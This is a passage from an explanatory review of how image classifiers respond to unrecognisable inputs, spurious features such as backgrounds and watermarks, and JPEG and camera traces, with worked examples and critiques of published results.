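The researchers also acknowledge that they have no proof that their combination of two methods converges, although each method has convergence guarantees on its own. For ResNet-18, a larger network with 100% test accuracy, the sampler initially found only logits between about −220 and −33. The run never finished, so the researchers draw no conclusions about that network's distribution.

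One of their estimates for the smaller network is also impossible. They report that images with a logit of 18 are rarer than those at the peak by a factor of e^5500, or about 10^2389. The factor cannot exceed about 10^1888, because the input space has only about that many images and any bin the sampler visited must contain at least one. The counts at the positive end are therefore unreliable, but this does not affect the finding that the sampled images were unrecognisable.

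### OmniInput and precision over every possible image

In a follow-up, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OMNIINPUT*, turned these counts into a score for the classifier. Precision is the share of images labelled 1 that really are 1s. To estimate it over the whole input space, people looked at sampled images from each logit bin and rated how much each resembled a 1, from 0 to 1. If r(z) is the average rating in the bin at logit z and ρ(z) is the number of images in that bin, the precision above a threshold λ is

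precision(λ) = Σ r(z) ρ(z) / Σ ρ(z), summed over all bins with z ≥ λ

The largest bin dominates this average. Suppose a bin of 10^900 images has a rating of 0.9 and another of 10^1000 images has a rating of 0. The precision across both is about 10^−100, even though the smaller bin contains mostly good 1s.

Three networks with similar test accuracies, between 97.9% and 99.95%, differed widely on this measure. The small convolutional network had almost no precision at any threshold. A ResNet trained on digits with added noise did best, with average ratings of 0.83 to 0.90 at logits from 40 to 43. A simple network with one hidden layer came second, but many of its "1s" looked like a 0 with black and white swapped.

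The researchers conclude that adding noise in training can help, but the evidence is weak. They left out the ResNet trained without noise because of sampling problems, so the best network can't be compared with a version trained without noise. The small convolutional network's precision stayed near zero even with noise training.

Precision was also almost zero for a ResNet that distinguished aeroplanes from cars in colour photographs with 93.3% test accuracy, because people could not recognise the sampled images at any logit. The estimated counts had not converged, but this has little effect on the precision, since the ratings were near zero in every bin. A different sampling method found the same kinds of images.

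The ratings required human judgment. The researchers tried to replace the human raters with the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard automatic measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones, but it gave similar scores to the ResNet's clear 1s and the small network's meaningless patterns. *Model-diff* (2024) later used output distributions to find where two language models agree and disagree.

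### The size of each class region

Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) measured the regions themselves in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, using a method called subspace tomography. The method relies on the fact that two flat shapes, placed at random and extended far enough, almost always meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space. In three-dimensional space, for example, a line and a plane almost always meet, but two lines almost always miss.

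A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values. The researchers started from a training image, such as a truck, and chose d random directions in input space. They then searched for an image that the classifier would label "cat", changing the truck only along combinations of those directions. With few directions, the search failed. They increased d until the search reliably found an image labeled "cat" with at least 50% confidence, and subtracted that d from 3,072 to estimate the dimension of the cat region.

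For a well-trained ResNet, all ten classes had regions with a dimension above 3,000. Changing a picture of something else along fewer than 72 random directions was therefore enough to make the network classify it as a cat.

This is surprising because photographs vary in far fewer ways. Fort and colleagues estimated the dimension of the photographs in a single class with three methods and got about 4.5, 98 and 260. If the network's cat region had followed the photographs closely, finding it would have taken a search along about 2,800 directions, even with the highest estimate. The region instead extends a long way in almost every direction that has nothing to do with cats.

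The dimension estimate measures how wide a region looks from the starting image, so a dimension of 3,000 out of 3,072 does not mean that the region contains 98% of all images. The search formula also does not keep pixel values within the valid range, so some of the "cats" may not be images that a file could store. A confidence of 50% is a low threshold for the "high-confidence" regions in the paper's title, although the researchers also tested other thresholds.

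Better networks usually had larger regions. The regions' dimension increased with more training images and wider layers, and it was higher in networks that were more robust to noise and other corruptions. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which cannot generalise, had smaller regions. One possible explanation is that a network needs a large "cat" region to classify noisy or blurred photographs of cats correctly. That region would then also include patterns with no cat in them, so a large region is not in itself a defect.

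Ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, were the exception. They improved accuracy but shrank the regions, probably because an image needs a high score from most of the networks to get a high average. This makes unrecognisable images harder to find, but Nguyen and colleagues still reached at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes when they evolved images against the average of three networks with different designs.

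### Confident predictions from 5% of the pixels

The searches above mostly build new patterns. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, instead removed pixels from real photographs. At each step, their algorithm masked the pixel whose removal reduced the network's confidence the least, replacing it with the average value over all images. It stopped when few of the original pixels were left.

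The networks classified CIFAR-10 images about as accurately with 95% of the pixels masked, leaving about 51 scattered pixels, as they did with the full images. A ResNet-18 scored 94.8% on the masked images and 95.2% on the originals, and its average confidence was slightly higher on the masked ones. Four people classified such masked images correctly 19.2% of the time, against 10% for guessing. Classifying an image with high confidence from parts that mean nothing to people is called overinterpretation.

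An ImageNet network needed about 9% of an image's pixels on average to reach 90% confidence. These pixels were often near the borders, away from the object. For a pizza, they showed the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they showed patches of sky.

Carter and colleagues tested whether overconfidence alone explained this result by training new networks on just the remaining 5% of pixels. These networks reached about 95% accuracy on test images reduced in the same way, compared with about 51% for networks trained on a random 5% of pixels. The researchers conclude that the selected pixels carry valid statistical signals, meaning patterns in the dataset that hold for both training and test images.

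The 95% figure probably does not support a conclusion this strong. The original network determined which pixels were kept in both the training and test images, based on how well they supported the class it had predicted from the full image. The selection of pixels may therefore reveal that prediction, and a new network could learn to use it. Consistent with this explanation, other networks trained on full photographs were only 26% to 29% accurate on one network's reduced images.

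The random pixels are a cleaner test because their selection doesn't depend on the class. An accuracy of 51% is five times the rate for guessing, so even sparse pixels contain a good deal of real information about the label. Some of it may just be colour, since a blue patch suggests an aeroplane, a ship or a bird.

Overinterpretation also seems to matter for ordinary accuracy. The networks needed fewer pixels to reach a given confidence on images they got wrong than on images they got right. Randomly deleting a fifth of the pixels during training and testing made the networks depend on larger parts of the image. For ResNet-18, this lowered accuracy on normal photographs from 95.2% to 94.2% but raised it on corrupted ones from 75.1% to 80.4%.

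### Unrecognisable images that keep their label

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reversed the usual adversarial example by changing a photograph so much that people could no longer recognise it, while the network still gave it the original, correct label. The search repeatedly adjusts the image to raise the network's confidence in that label, and pushes the image further from the original photograph if it is still too close.

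On CIFAR-10, the network kept the original label for every image, with confidence close to 100%. In a pilot with five people, recognition fell from 85% on clean photographs to 63% after moderate changes and 8% after the largest ones. The 8% figure comes from only 12 judgements, but recognition by CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with captions, also fell, to 24% on the most altered images.

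Fooling images are still easy to make in 2026, at least for the fairly old network designs in this study and a small vision transformer. Adversarial training, the usual defence against small changes to an image, did not help. Detectors that rely on the network's confidence caught none of the images. A detector that measured distance in the network's internal features caught all of them for one network, but none after Borji added that distance to the search.

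The images were much less effective against other networks. A second network kept the original label for about 97% of altered MNIST digits, 36% of CIFAR-10 photographs and 10% of ImageNet photographs. For realistic images, the search therefore seems to exploit details of one network.

### Does any of this matter if nobody submits noise?

The counts of images at each logit give every possible image equal weight. In *OMNIINPUT*, Liu and colleagues defend this as the natural choice without prior knowledge of what the classifier will receive. But people who deploy a digit reader know quite a lot about its inputs. In most MNIST digits, about four fifths of the pixels are black, while the chance that an image drawn uniformly at random has at least 600 of its 784 pixels black is below 10^−1250. Equal weighting therefore gives practically no weight to the images a user would submit.

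The near-zero precision is therefore close to meaningless as an estimate of everyday risk. Suppose one in 1,000 images sent to the 0-versus-1 classifier is static, perhaps from a faulty scanner, and the classifier confidently mislabels every one. These errors would affect 0.1% of submissions, and its ordinary mistakes on real digits, at 2.2%, would be about 22 times as common. Real accidents such as the misfiled knee X-ray are also nothing like uniform draws, so their frequency and consequences need to be measured separately.

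The objection is much weaker against a deliberate attack, because the attacker chooses the image and needs only one that fools the network, however rare such images are. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition camera that accepts a pattern of static, which bystanders might not recognise as an attack. The attacker must still find such an image, and that depends on access to the network. Only about a fifth of the images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved on one ImageNet network got the same label from a network with a different design.

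The searches might also help diagnose which features a network uses, even if nobody ever submits the images they find. Liu and colleagues argue that if the small network relied on the shapes of digits, more of its high-scoring images would contain those shapes. This doesn't quite follow, because a network could use both shape and darkness on real digits and still give a high logit to images that are merely dark. Far more dark images lack a well-formed 1 than contain one, so uniform sampling would then return mostly dark images without strokes. The samples show that darkness may be sufficient for a high logit, and an experimenter could test its importance on real 1s by brightening their backgrounds.

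The same distinction applies to overinterpretation, which is closer to ordinary use because its pixels come from real photographs. The masked image of the traffic light shows that patches of sky were enough for the label, but not that they were necessary, since the traffic light itself might also be enough. Only testing the network on photographs of traffic lights in front of brick walls would show whether it misses them there.

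## Spurious features and why test accuracy does not reveal them

A network that recognises traffic lights by patches of sky can score well on a test set, because most photographs of traffic lights include some sky. Test images usually come from the same source as the training images, so a feature that correlates with the label in one set also correlates with it in the other.

### What makes a feature spurious

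A feature is spurious for a label if it is correlated with the label in the training data but could change without changing the correct label. For example, grass is spurious for "cow" if most cows in the training images stand on grass, because a cow on sand is still a cow. The animal's shape is a core feature, because nothing without it would count as a cow. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) similarly defines core attributes as those that are always part of the object and spurious attributes as those that are likely to appear with it. It acknowledges that its formal definition is incomplete.

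A feature's association with the label is easy to measure. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides the feature's frequency within a class by its frequency overall, so a ratio of 1 means no association. In Waterbirds, a standard collection of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, 95% of the waterbirds in the training set have water behind them. If waterbirds and landbirds were equally common, half of all the images would show water and the ratio would be 1.9. But webbed feet would also have a high ratio. The feet are core and the water is spurious only because of what "waterbird" means, which no statistic computed from the images can determine.

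Grass can be spurious in a collection of images even if a particular network ignores it. A shortcut is a decision rule, so a network that ignores the grass has not learned that shortcut. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) uses "spurious" more narrowly, for features that a classifier has picked up, and calls such a feature harmful if it triggers the label when the object is absent. In one example, a classifier labelled bees on a bird feeder as "hummingbird".

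A confounder is something that affects both the feature and the label. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia classifier that identified almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from, for example by a metal token on the scan. It combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. The hospital is the confounder, and the token is the spurious feature.

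Random noise, such as the grain in a photograph, has no lasting association with the label. A network can memorise the grain in its training images, but test images have different grain, so an ordinary test exposes the mistake.

Some features are harder to classify as spurious or core. Water behind a ship is spurious when the label is "ship", since a ship in dry dock is still a ship, but it would be core if the label were "ship at sea". Fingers beside a sticking plaster are spurious because a plaster in its box is still a plaster. However, a plaster wrapped around a finger takes its curve from the finger, so a network that responds to the curve is responding partly to the plaster and partly to the finger.

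Suppose a hospital uses a portable scanner for patients who are too ill to leave their beds. The look of its images is a spurious feature for "pneumonia", because scanning a healthy person with it would not make them ill. That look is still evidence of illness at this hospital, because the illness itself leads staff to choose that scanner. Unlike with the metal token, no confounder is needed to explain the correlation.

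### Two classifiers that the test set cannot tell apart

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, each compute a logit for "cow" from two properties, shape and background. Shape is +1 if the image contains a cow-shaped animal and −1 otherwise. Background is +1 for grass and −1 for anything else. A's logit is shape plus twice background, and B's is twice shape plus background. The sigmoid function turns each logit into a probability.

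| Image | Shape | Background | A: logit | A: "cow" | B: logit | B: "cow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | +1 | +1 | 3 | 95.3% | 3 | 95.3% |
| No cow, no grass | −1 | −1 | −3 | 4.7% | −3 | 4.7% |
| Cow on a beach | +1 | −1 | −1 | 26.9% | 1 | 73.1% |
| Empty meadow | −1 | +1 | 1 | 73.1% | −1 | 26.9% |

If every training and test image belongs to one of the first two rows, A and B are both 100% accurate and give identical outputs, including confidence. Testing on more images of the same types would not reveal a difference. Any two weights that add up to 3 would do equally well, including 0 for shape and 3 for background, which would make the output depend only on the background. The classifiers differ only on combinations of shape and background that do not appear in the training or test images.

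The problem extends beyond this toy example. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, points out that two causal explanations can fit the same training data but differ on which feature will stay reliable. Choosing between them requires information beyond that data, such as background labels, edited images or an assumption about the task.

Real test sets usually contain a few exceptions, but they barely affect average accuracy. If 1% of the test images were cows on beaches, A would score 99% and B 100%. Researchers therefore group the images by label and spurious feature and report accuracy on the worst group, which for A would be 0%. When Dharmasiri and colleagues trained networks on smaller and smaller random subsets of Waterbirds, average accuracy stayed high while worst-group accuracy fell substantially.

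An image classifier may reach high accuracy even when the object is not in the picture. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes an experiment on Yale Faces B, a collection of portraits taken under controlled conditions. Researchers cut a seemingly blank 20-by-20-pixel corner from each portrait and trained a network on the corners alone. The network identified the person 87.8% of the time, compared with about 3.6% for guessing. Good accuracy on the full portraits therefore does not show that a network recognises faces.

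### Why training favours the simpler cue

Among rules that fit the data equally well, such as A and B, training tends to settle on the one whose cue is easiest to compute from the pixels. This is known as simplicity bias. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the locations, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Which cue is easiest depends partly on the network's design. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the image.

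The cow example can show how a classifier comes to rely more on one cue than another. Training changes each weight in proportion to the number it multiplies. Suppose the network's earlier layers encode shape as ±1 but background as ±1.41, perhaps because the grass covers more pixels than the cow. If both weights start at zero, the background's weight stays 1.41 times the shape's weight throughout training. Each cue contributes its weight times its number to the logit, so the background contributes about twice as much as the shape (1.41 × 1.41), which produces classifier A.

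Alavi derived the same pattern for linear classifiers. If the training data contain no exceptions, each cue's contribution grows with the square of its size. If every cue is sometimes wrong and there is unlimited data, each cue's contribution depends on its reliability instead of its size. A few training images of cows on beaches would thus help a linear classifier a great deal.

A deep network may rely on a spurious feature even when a more reliable one is available. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a cue's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They created data with a core cue that was right 90% of the time and a less reliable cue that they made larger. When the size difference was big enough, networks preferred the less reliable cue. Linear models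 showed little of this bias, but adding a single layer of ReLU units produced it, and further layers made it stronger.

Hermann and colleagues found the same thing in simple pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where the colours indicated the label. A ResNet-18 relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when its colour predicted the label less reliably. They suggest that this may be why networks often use backgrounds, which tend to be larger than the objects in front of them.

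### An experiment with swapped backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested how much networks use backgrounds in real photographs. They took ImageNet photographs from nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and fish, cut out the objects and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In one version, the background came from another photograph of the same class, and in the other it came from a randomly chosen class. Pasting left rough edges in both versions, so a difference in accuracy between them should be due to the background.

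Networks trained on the nine classes were 13 to 22 percentage points less accurate on images with random backgrounds. The drop was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet, and the researchers could not explain why it was smaller. Networks trained on backgrounds with the object removed classified roughly 40% to 50% of images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers could also find a background that made a network predict the background's class. This figure counts an object if any one of many backgrounds caused the error, so it is weak evidence of how often a typical change of scene would cause one. The researchers also estimated that a network needed the background to classify about 35% of the images correctly. That estimate is probably too high, because it includes every image that the network classified correctly with the original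 background but incorrectly with a random one. The new background may have misled the network on some images that it could have classified without the original background.

Training a network on images with random backgrounds made it 17.3 percentage points more accurate on such images, but somewhat less accurate on unaltered photographs. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were generally better at classifying images from the background alone, but they also lost less accuracy when the background changed. Their higher ImageNet accuracy therefore did not come only from exploiting backgrounds.

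### Several shortcuts at once

Most photographs contain more than one spurious feature. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a collection called UrbanCars, in which the task is to tell city cars from country cars. Each picture has a city or country background and an added object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background matches the car 95% of the time, and so does the object. A normally trained network scored 97.6% on test images weighted in the same proportions, but its accuracy varied widely between groups:

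| Background | Added object | Share of training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the car | Matches the car | 90.25% | About 99% |
| Does not match | Matches the car | 4.75% | 82.3% |
| Matches the car | Does not match | 4.75% | 86.4% |
| Does not match | Does not match | 0.25% | 28.4% |

An accuracy of 28.4% is well below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. But even if the network had misclassified every image in the last row, its overall accuracy would have been less than 0.2 percentage points lower.

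The researchers then tried Group DRO, a training method that focuses on whichever group has the highest loss. With labels for the backgrounds only, the drop in accuracy on mismatched backgrounds shrank from 14.6 to 4.2 points, but the drop on mismatched objects grew from 11.3 to 26.9. With labels for the objects only, the object drop almost disappeared, but the background drop roughly doubled, from 15.4 to 31.4 points. They called this the Whac-A-Mole problem, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. With both sets of labels, both drops shrank, but overall accuracy fell to 91.6%.

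Alavi's analysis offers an explanation that does not require the network to rely more on the remaining shortcut. Suppose the car's shape adds 2 to the logit of the correct class, a matching background adds 3 and a matching object adds 1.5. A mismatch subtracts the same amount. If only the background is mismatched, the total is 2 − 3 + 1.5 = 0.5, which is just enough for a correct answer. Removing the object's influence leaves 2 − 3 = −1, and the answer becomes wrong because the object no longer compensates for the misleading background. When both are mismatched, however, the same change raises the total from −2.5 to −1, so the worst case can improve while images with only a mismatched background get worse.

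Alavi saw the same thing after pasting birds onto real photographs and adding a watermark as a second spurious feature. Training on images with swapped backgrounds lowered accuracy on birds for which only the watermark was misleading from 97.3% to 93.5%. But worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4%, and reached 98.2% when the training images varied both features. A growing gap for one shortcut is a reason to check the other groups, but it does not prove that the correction failed overall.

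Li and colleagues also found an accidental shortcut in ImageNet. Many of its training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, apparently from the websites of carton factories. When the researchers added a similar watermark to all the test images, the overall accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. None of the original test images of cartons had the watermark, and the network recognised only 48% of them. That low score suggested a problem with this class but did not reveal the cause.

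### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, where the loss for an image is −ln of the probability assigned to the correct label. If L_g is the average loss in group g and n_g is that group's share of the images, the two objectives are

ordinary training: minimise Σ n_g L_g

Group DRO: minimise the largest L_g

Suppose again that 1% of the images are cows on beaches. Classifier A has a loss of 1.31 on them and B has a loss of 0.31, while both have a loss of 0.05 on the rest. The average loss is 0.061 for A and 0.051 for B, so ordinary training favors B only slightly. Group DRO instead compares the losses on the worst group, which are 1.31 and 0.31. It requires a group label for every training image, so someone has to label the backgrounds as well as the animals.

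Last-layer retraining needs fewer of these labels. Engineers train a network normally, then freeze all its layers except the last. In one version, deep feature reweighting (DFR), they train a new last layer on a smaller held-out set with equal numbers from each group. Half the cow images and half the other images in this set would show grass, so the background would no longer predict the label. The method assumes that the frozen layers already encode the cow's shape and that the old last layer gave it too little weight.

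Some researchers had reported gains from last-layer retraining even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested whether the way training shapes the last layer could explain these gains, but their experiments did not support that explanation. When they varied the balance between common and rare groups in both stages, retraining generally beat ordinary training only if the held-out set was better balanced. Methods that appear to work without group labels mostly improve the balance indirectly, for example by giving more weight to images that the first network got wrong. The benefit therefore seems to come more from the balance of the data than from the two-stage procedure.

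The groups do not have to be exactly equal in size. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) used an algorithm to choose unequal group sizes for retraining last layers, and worst-group accuracy did not fall on Waterbirds or CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. This could save money where images of rare groups are expensive to collect.

Recent studies disagree about which method is better. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), Group DRO usually outperformed DFR, probably because it can change every layer, and methods that correct a network using explanations of its decisions did better than both. But DFR came out ahead of Group DRO on four of the five collections in Alavi's tests. These are the worst-group accuracies:

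| Collection | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 86.3% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 80.5% | 86.9% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | 87.6% | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, easier version | 55.1% | 80.1% | 71.9% |
| Spawrious, harder version | 34.1% | 40.2% | 44.1% |

Spawrious is a collection in which the background is the spurious feature. In its harder version, each class goes with several backgrounds.

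The ranking of methods can reverse even on a single dataset. In the UrbanCars experiments by Li and colleagues, accuracy on images with both features mismatched was about 75% for Group DRO and 45% for DFR. Differences in training details therefore seem large enough to change the ranking, and it is too early to claim that one method is best in general.

Retraining only the last layer depends on the earlier layers having learned the core feature. Alavi also tested a method that replaces group labels with edited images. With a network pretrained on ImageNet, retraining only the last layer this way gave a worst-group accuracy of 95.7% on birds, almost as good as retraining everything. A network trained from scratch on cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts reached only 19.0%, compared with 71.3% when all its layers were retrained, because the new last layer could not use a shape that the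 earlier layers had never encoded.

All these gains also concern shortcuts that somebody has already identified. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that testing a model on known shortcuts confirms only that it avoids those, and that it may instead rely on others that are still unknown.

### Do large vision-language models still use spurious features?

Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from huge collections of web images and captions. Without further training, they can classify an image by choosing the closest match from a set of short descriptions, such as "a photo of a jeep". One might hope that such varied data includes enough cows on beaches to make the background unimportant.

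A larger dataset collected from the same web can repeat a spurious correlation instead of breaking it, as happened with the carton watermark. Li and colleagues found that adding this watermark to images raised the accuracy of three CLIP models on cartons by 12 to 16 points. LAION, the web collection used to train two of these models, also contains watermarked cartons.

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public vision-language models in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. Larger models tended to be more accurate on ImageNet, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between size and accuracy. The correlation between size and worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on CelebA, where sex is the spurious feature for hair colour, and only 0.05 on UrbanCars. Size helped most on UrbanCars pictures where the background and object both matched the car, which suggests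 that larger models improve partly by using context better.

Models with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy also differed greatly on UrbanCars. Two that scored about 83% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2%. These figures may exaggerate the role of backgrounds, because a model that calls almost every car a country car would have a very low worst-group accuracy even if it ignored the background. The models' accuracy also depends on how the descriptions are worded, although the overall trends were similar with a different set of descriptions.

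In comparisons that varied only model size, larger models averaged 4.2 points lower worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Worst-group accuracy rose with size in 12 comparisons and fell in 13, so the evidence suggests that increasing size is an unreliable remedy, but not that it is harmful.

The amount of training data was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.41 on UrbanCars. Sarridis and colleagues also credit careful data selection with a gain of about 25 points. Models trained on one curated collection averaged 78.7%, while those trained on an uncurated collection of similar size averaged 54.1%, but this comparison does not hold the model's design constant. In a closer comparison from the same results, models trained on the filtered and unfiltered versions of a collection of about a billion images both averaged 62.0%. Selection may help, but the size of the benefit is unclear.

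The largest model in the study had 3.6 billion parameters, and all the models match images with text, so the results may not carry over to much larger models that answer questions in free text. But models of the type studied clearly relied on spurious features in 2026. *SPELUNKA* (2026), an automated search for unexpected associations in vision-language models, also reports meaningful biases in several domains.

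### When context is legitimate evidence

Classifiers should not always ignore context. Xiao and colleagues point out that people use backgrounds too, and may need them when an object is blurred or distorted. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) found 17 ImageNet classes for which spurious features corrected mistakes caused by core features, and advises against removing all spurious features without checking each class.

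Suppose cows appear in half of all images, a blurry shape indicates the correct label 90% of the time, and the background does so 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, the best classifier gives shape a weight of ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.197 and background a weight of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944. For a cow-like shape on a beach, the logit is 2.197 − 2.944 = −0.747, which corresponds to a 32% chance of a cow. The classifier therefore predicts "no cow", which is correct for 68% of such images, but it misclassifies every actual cow on a beach.

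If a clearer view of the animal made shape right 99% of the time, the same calculation would give shape a weight of 4.595 and put the chance of a cow at 84%. A classifier that still answered "not a cow" would be giving the background more weight than the evidence justifies. Hermann and colleagues measure shortcut bias as how much more a classifier relies on the shortcut than the best possible classifier would.

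The weight of 2.944 is also correct only while the background matches the label 95% of the time. On a coast where cows graze by the sea as often as inland, the background might be no guide to the label and should then have a weight of zero, but the trained classifier would still use 2.944. Context is therefore not good evidence when its correlation with the label may differ where the classifier is used, and accuracy measured on data from the original source cannot reveal that difference.

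Even a stable correlation can be the wrong thing for a classifier to use. In the hospital with the portable scanner, the doctor already knows which scanner the staff used, so a classifier that mostly detects the scanner adds little to the diagnosis. It is also likely to miss pneumonia in patients who could walk to the ordinary scanner, and these patients may benefit most from an early diagnosis. If the cue is a person's apparent race or sex, the classifier repeatedly makes errors on the same group, even if the cue improves average accuracy.

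## Compression, resizing and camera traces as spurious features

Some spurious features are much harder to notice than the grass in photographs of cows, because they consist of tiny changes in pixel values. Cameras leave these metadata traces in an image, and so does software that compresses, resizes or sharpens it. Many image files also contain Exif tags, which are written notes about the camera and its settings, but a classifier normally receives only the pixels.

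### How JPEG leaves a pattern

JPEG, the usual file format for photographs, saves space by discarding detail that people are unlikely to miss. The software first separates brightness from colour. By default, it then keeps only one colour value for each 2-by-2 group of pixels, because the eye is less sensitive to colour than to brightness. This is called chroma subsampling. Next, the software divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 values and describes each block as a sum of 64 fixed wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size. Lowering the quality setting, which goes up to 100, makes the steps larger and the file smaller.

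Suppose compression rounds the strength of one wave pattern to the nearest multiple of 10. Strengths of 37 and 42 both become 40, and throughout the saved image that pattern's strength is close to a multiple of 10, whereas in an unprocessed photograph it could take any value. People cannot see a shift of two or three units, but a network can detect the rounding. The strength of a wave pattern is a weighted sum of pixel values, and units in the network's first layer compute sums of this kind. Later layers can detect the rounding by combining these sums from many blocks. Resizing also leaves traces. For example, enlarging an image fills in new pixels with averages of their neighbours, so nearby values are more alike than in an untouched photograph.

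### Traces in 47 encoders

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested how much of this information survives in the features of 47 pretrained encoders. Twenty-four were vision-language models such as CLIP, 11 had learned from labelled photographs, and 12 were self-supervised, meaning they had learned without labels or captions, for instance by matching altered copies of the same photograph. The researchers kept each encoder fixed and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the image from the encoder's features. If a probe does better than guessing, the features contain information about that property.

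The researchers saved ImageNet photographs with six JPEG settings (qualities of 75, 85 and 95, each with and without chroma subsampling). They also made versions with three levels of sharpening and three sizes. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time for the JPEG setting and 33% for sharpening and size. With the best vision-language encoders, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on each of the three tasks. Self-supervised encoders generally retained the least information about the processing.

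The camera can't be changed after a photograph is taken, so to test for camera traces the researchers collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with Exif tags. A photograph's subject can reveal the camera, since people who photograph birds tend to use long lenses. To prevent this, the researchers masked the central 95% of each image, leaving a thin border in which the encoders could no longer recognise objects. They also made sure no photographer appeared in both the training and test images. With every vision-language encoder, the probe identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and with some more than 30%, compared with 11% for guessing. This result is much weaker than the one for JPEG, although the probe had only 5% of each image to work with.

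A trace that a probe can find may not affect which object a classifier recognises. To test whether it does, Ramos and colleagues labelled each test image by its nearest neighbours, the training images with the most similar features. They compared accuracy when only the training images of the correct class had the test image's JPEG setting with accuracy when only those of the wrong classes had it. The difference was substantial for some encoders, and the effects were largest for JPEG and for vision-language models. When all the training images had one setting and the test image had another, accuracy usually fell only slightly.

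An invented example shows how these results fit together. Suppose two images of the same class have a similarity of 0.60, two images of different classes have a similarity of 0.50, and a shared JPEG setting adds 0.15. If no training image shares the test image's setting, the correct class still scores higher, at 0.60 to 0.50. If only training images from the wrong classes share it, those classes score higher, at 0.65 to 0.60. The usual robustness test would therefore miss the problem, because it degrades all the test images in the same way.

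The researchers acknowledge that these conditions were extreme, because each test image had its own specially processed training set. People would also probably notice the strongest sharpening, which multiplied fine detail by four.

For cameras, the researchers built PairCams, a collection of 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair shows the same object or scene from the same angle, taken once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find its pair among photographs of different scenes. Some encoders were almost always right when the other photographs came from the opposite type of camera to the query, but their success rate could fall below 85% when the other photographs came from the same type. Every encoder did worse in the second case. The pairing rules out differences in subject, but phones and older cameras also differ in visible ways,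 such as colour and contrast, so the effect may not come only from traces that people cannot see.

### Correlations in the training data

Ramos and colleagues did not establish why the encoders retain these traces. A follow-up paper, *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the cause is shortcut learning, in which traces help predict the label because images of some classes more often come from certain cameras or software.

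They measured this association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (one label determines the other):

V = √(χ² / (n(m − 1)))

Here n is the number of images and m is the number of classes or the number of JPEG settings, whichever is smaller. The statistic χ² measures how far the counts are from what they would be if class and setting were unrelated. Suppose a collection has 100 images of cows and 100 of horses. If 60 cow images and 40 horse images have JPEG quality 75 and the rest have quality 95, every count is 10 away from the expected 50. Then χ² is 4 × 10²/50 = 8, and V is √(8/200) = 0.2.

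V was 0.047 for ImageNet-1k, the standard collection with 1,000 classes, and 0.067 for ImageNet-21k, a larger one with almost 22,000. Part of both figures may be noise, because with so many classes, chance variation in the counts would give a V of about 0.028 and 0.039 even if class and setting were unrelated. Subtracting the squares of these chance values from the squares of the measured ones, then taking square roots, leaves roughly 0.038 and 0.054, so the association still seems stronger in the larger collection. Networks pretrained on that collection also retained more information about traces, and the traces interfered more with their object recognition. But the two collections differ in many other ways, so the cause is unclear from this comparison.

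Stojnić and colleagues therefore created the correlation themselves. They defined 22 JPEG settings (11 qualities, each with and without chroma subsampling) and randomly assigned one to each ImageNet class. They then recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise, which makes V roughly equal to p. They trained a new ResNet-50 for each of seven values of p.

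As p increased, probes became better at identifying JPEG settings from the network's features. They also became better at identifying resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, which the researchers had not tied to the classes. Accuracy on the original test images fell when the correlation was strong. It rose on test images with the same artificial pairing of class and setting, as expected if the network had learned a shortcut.

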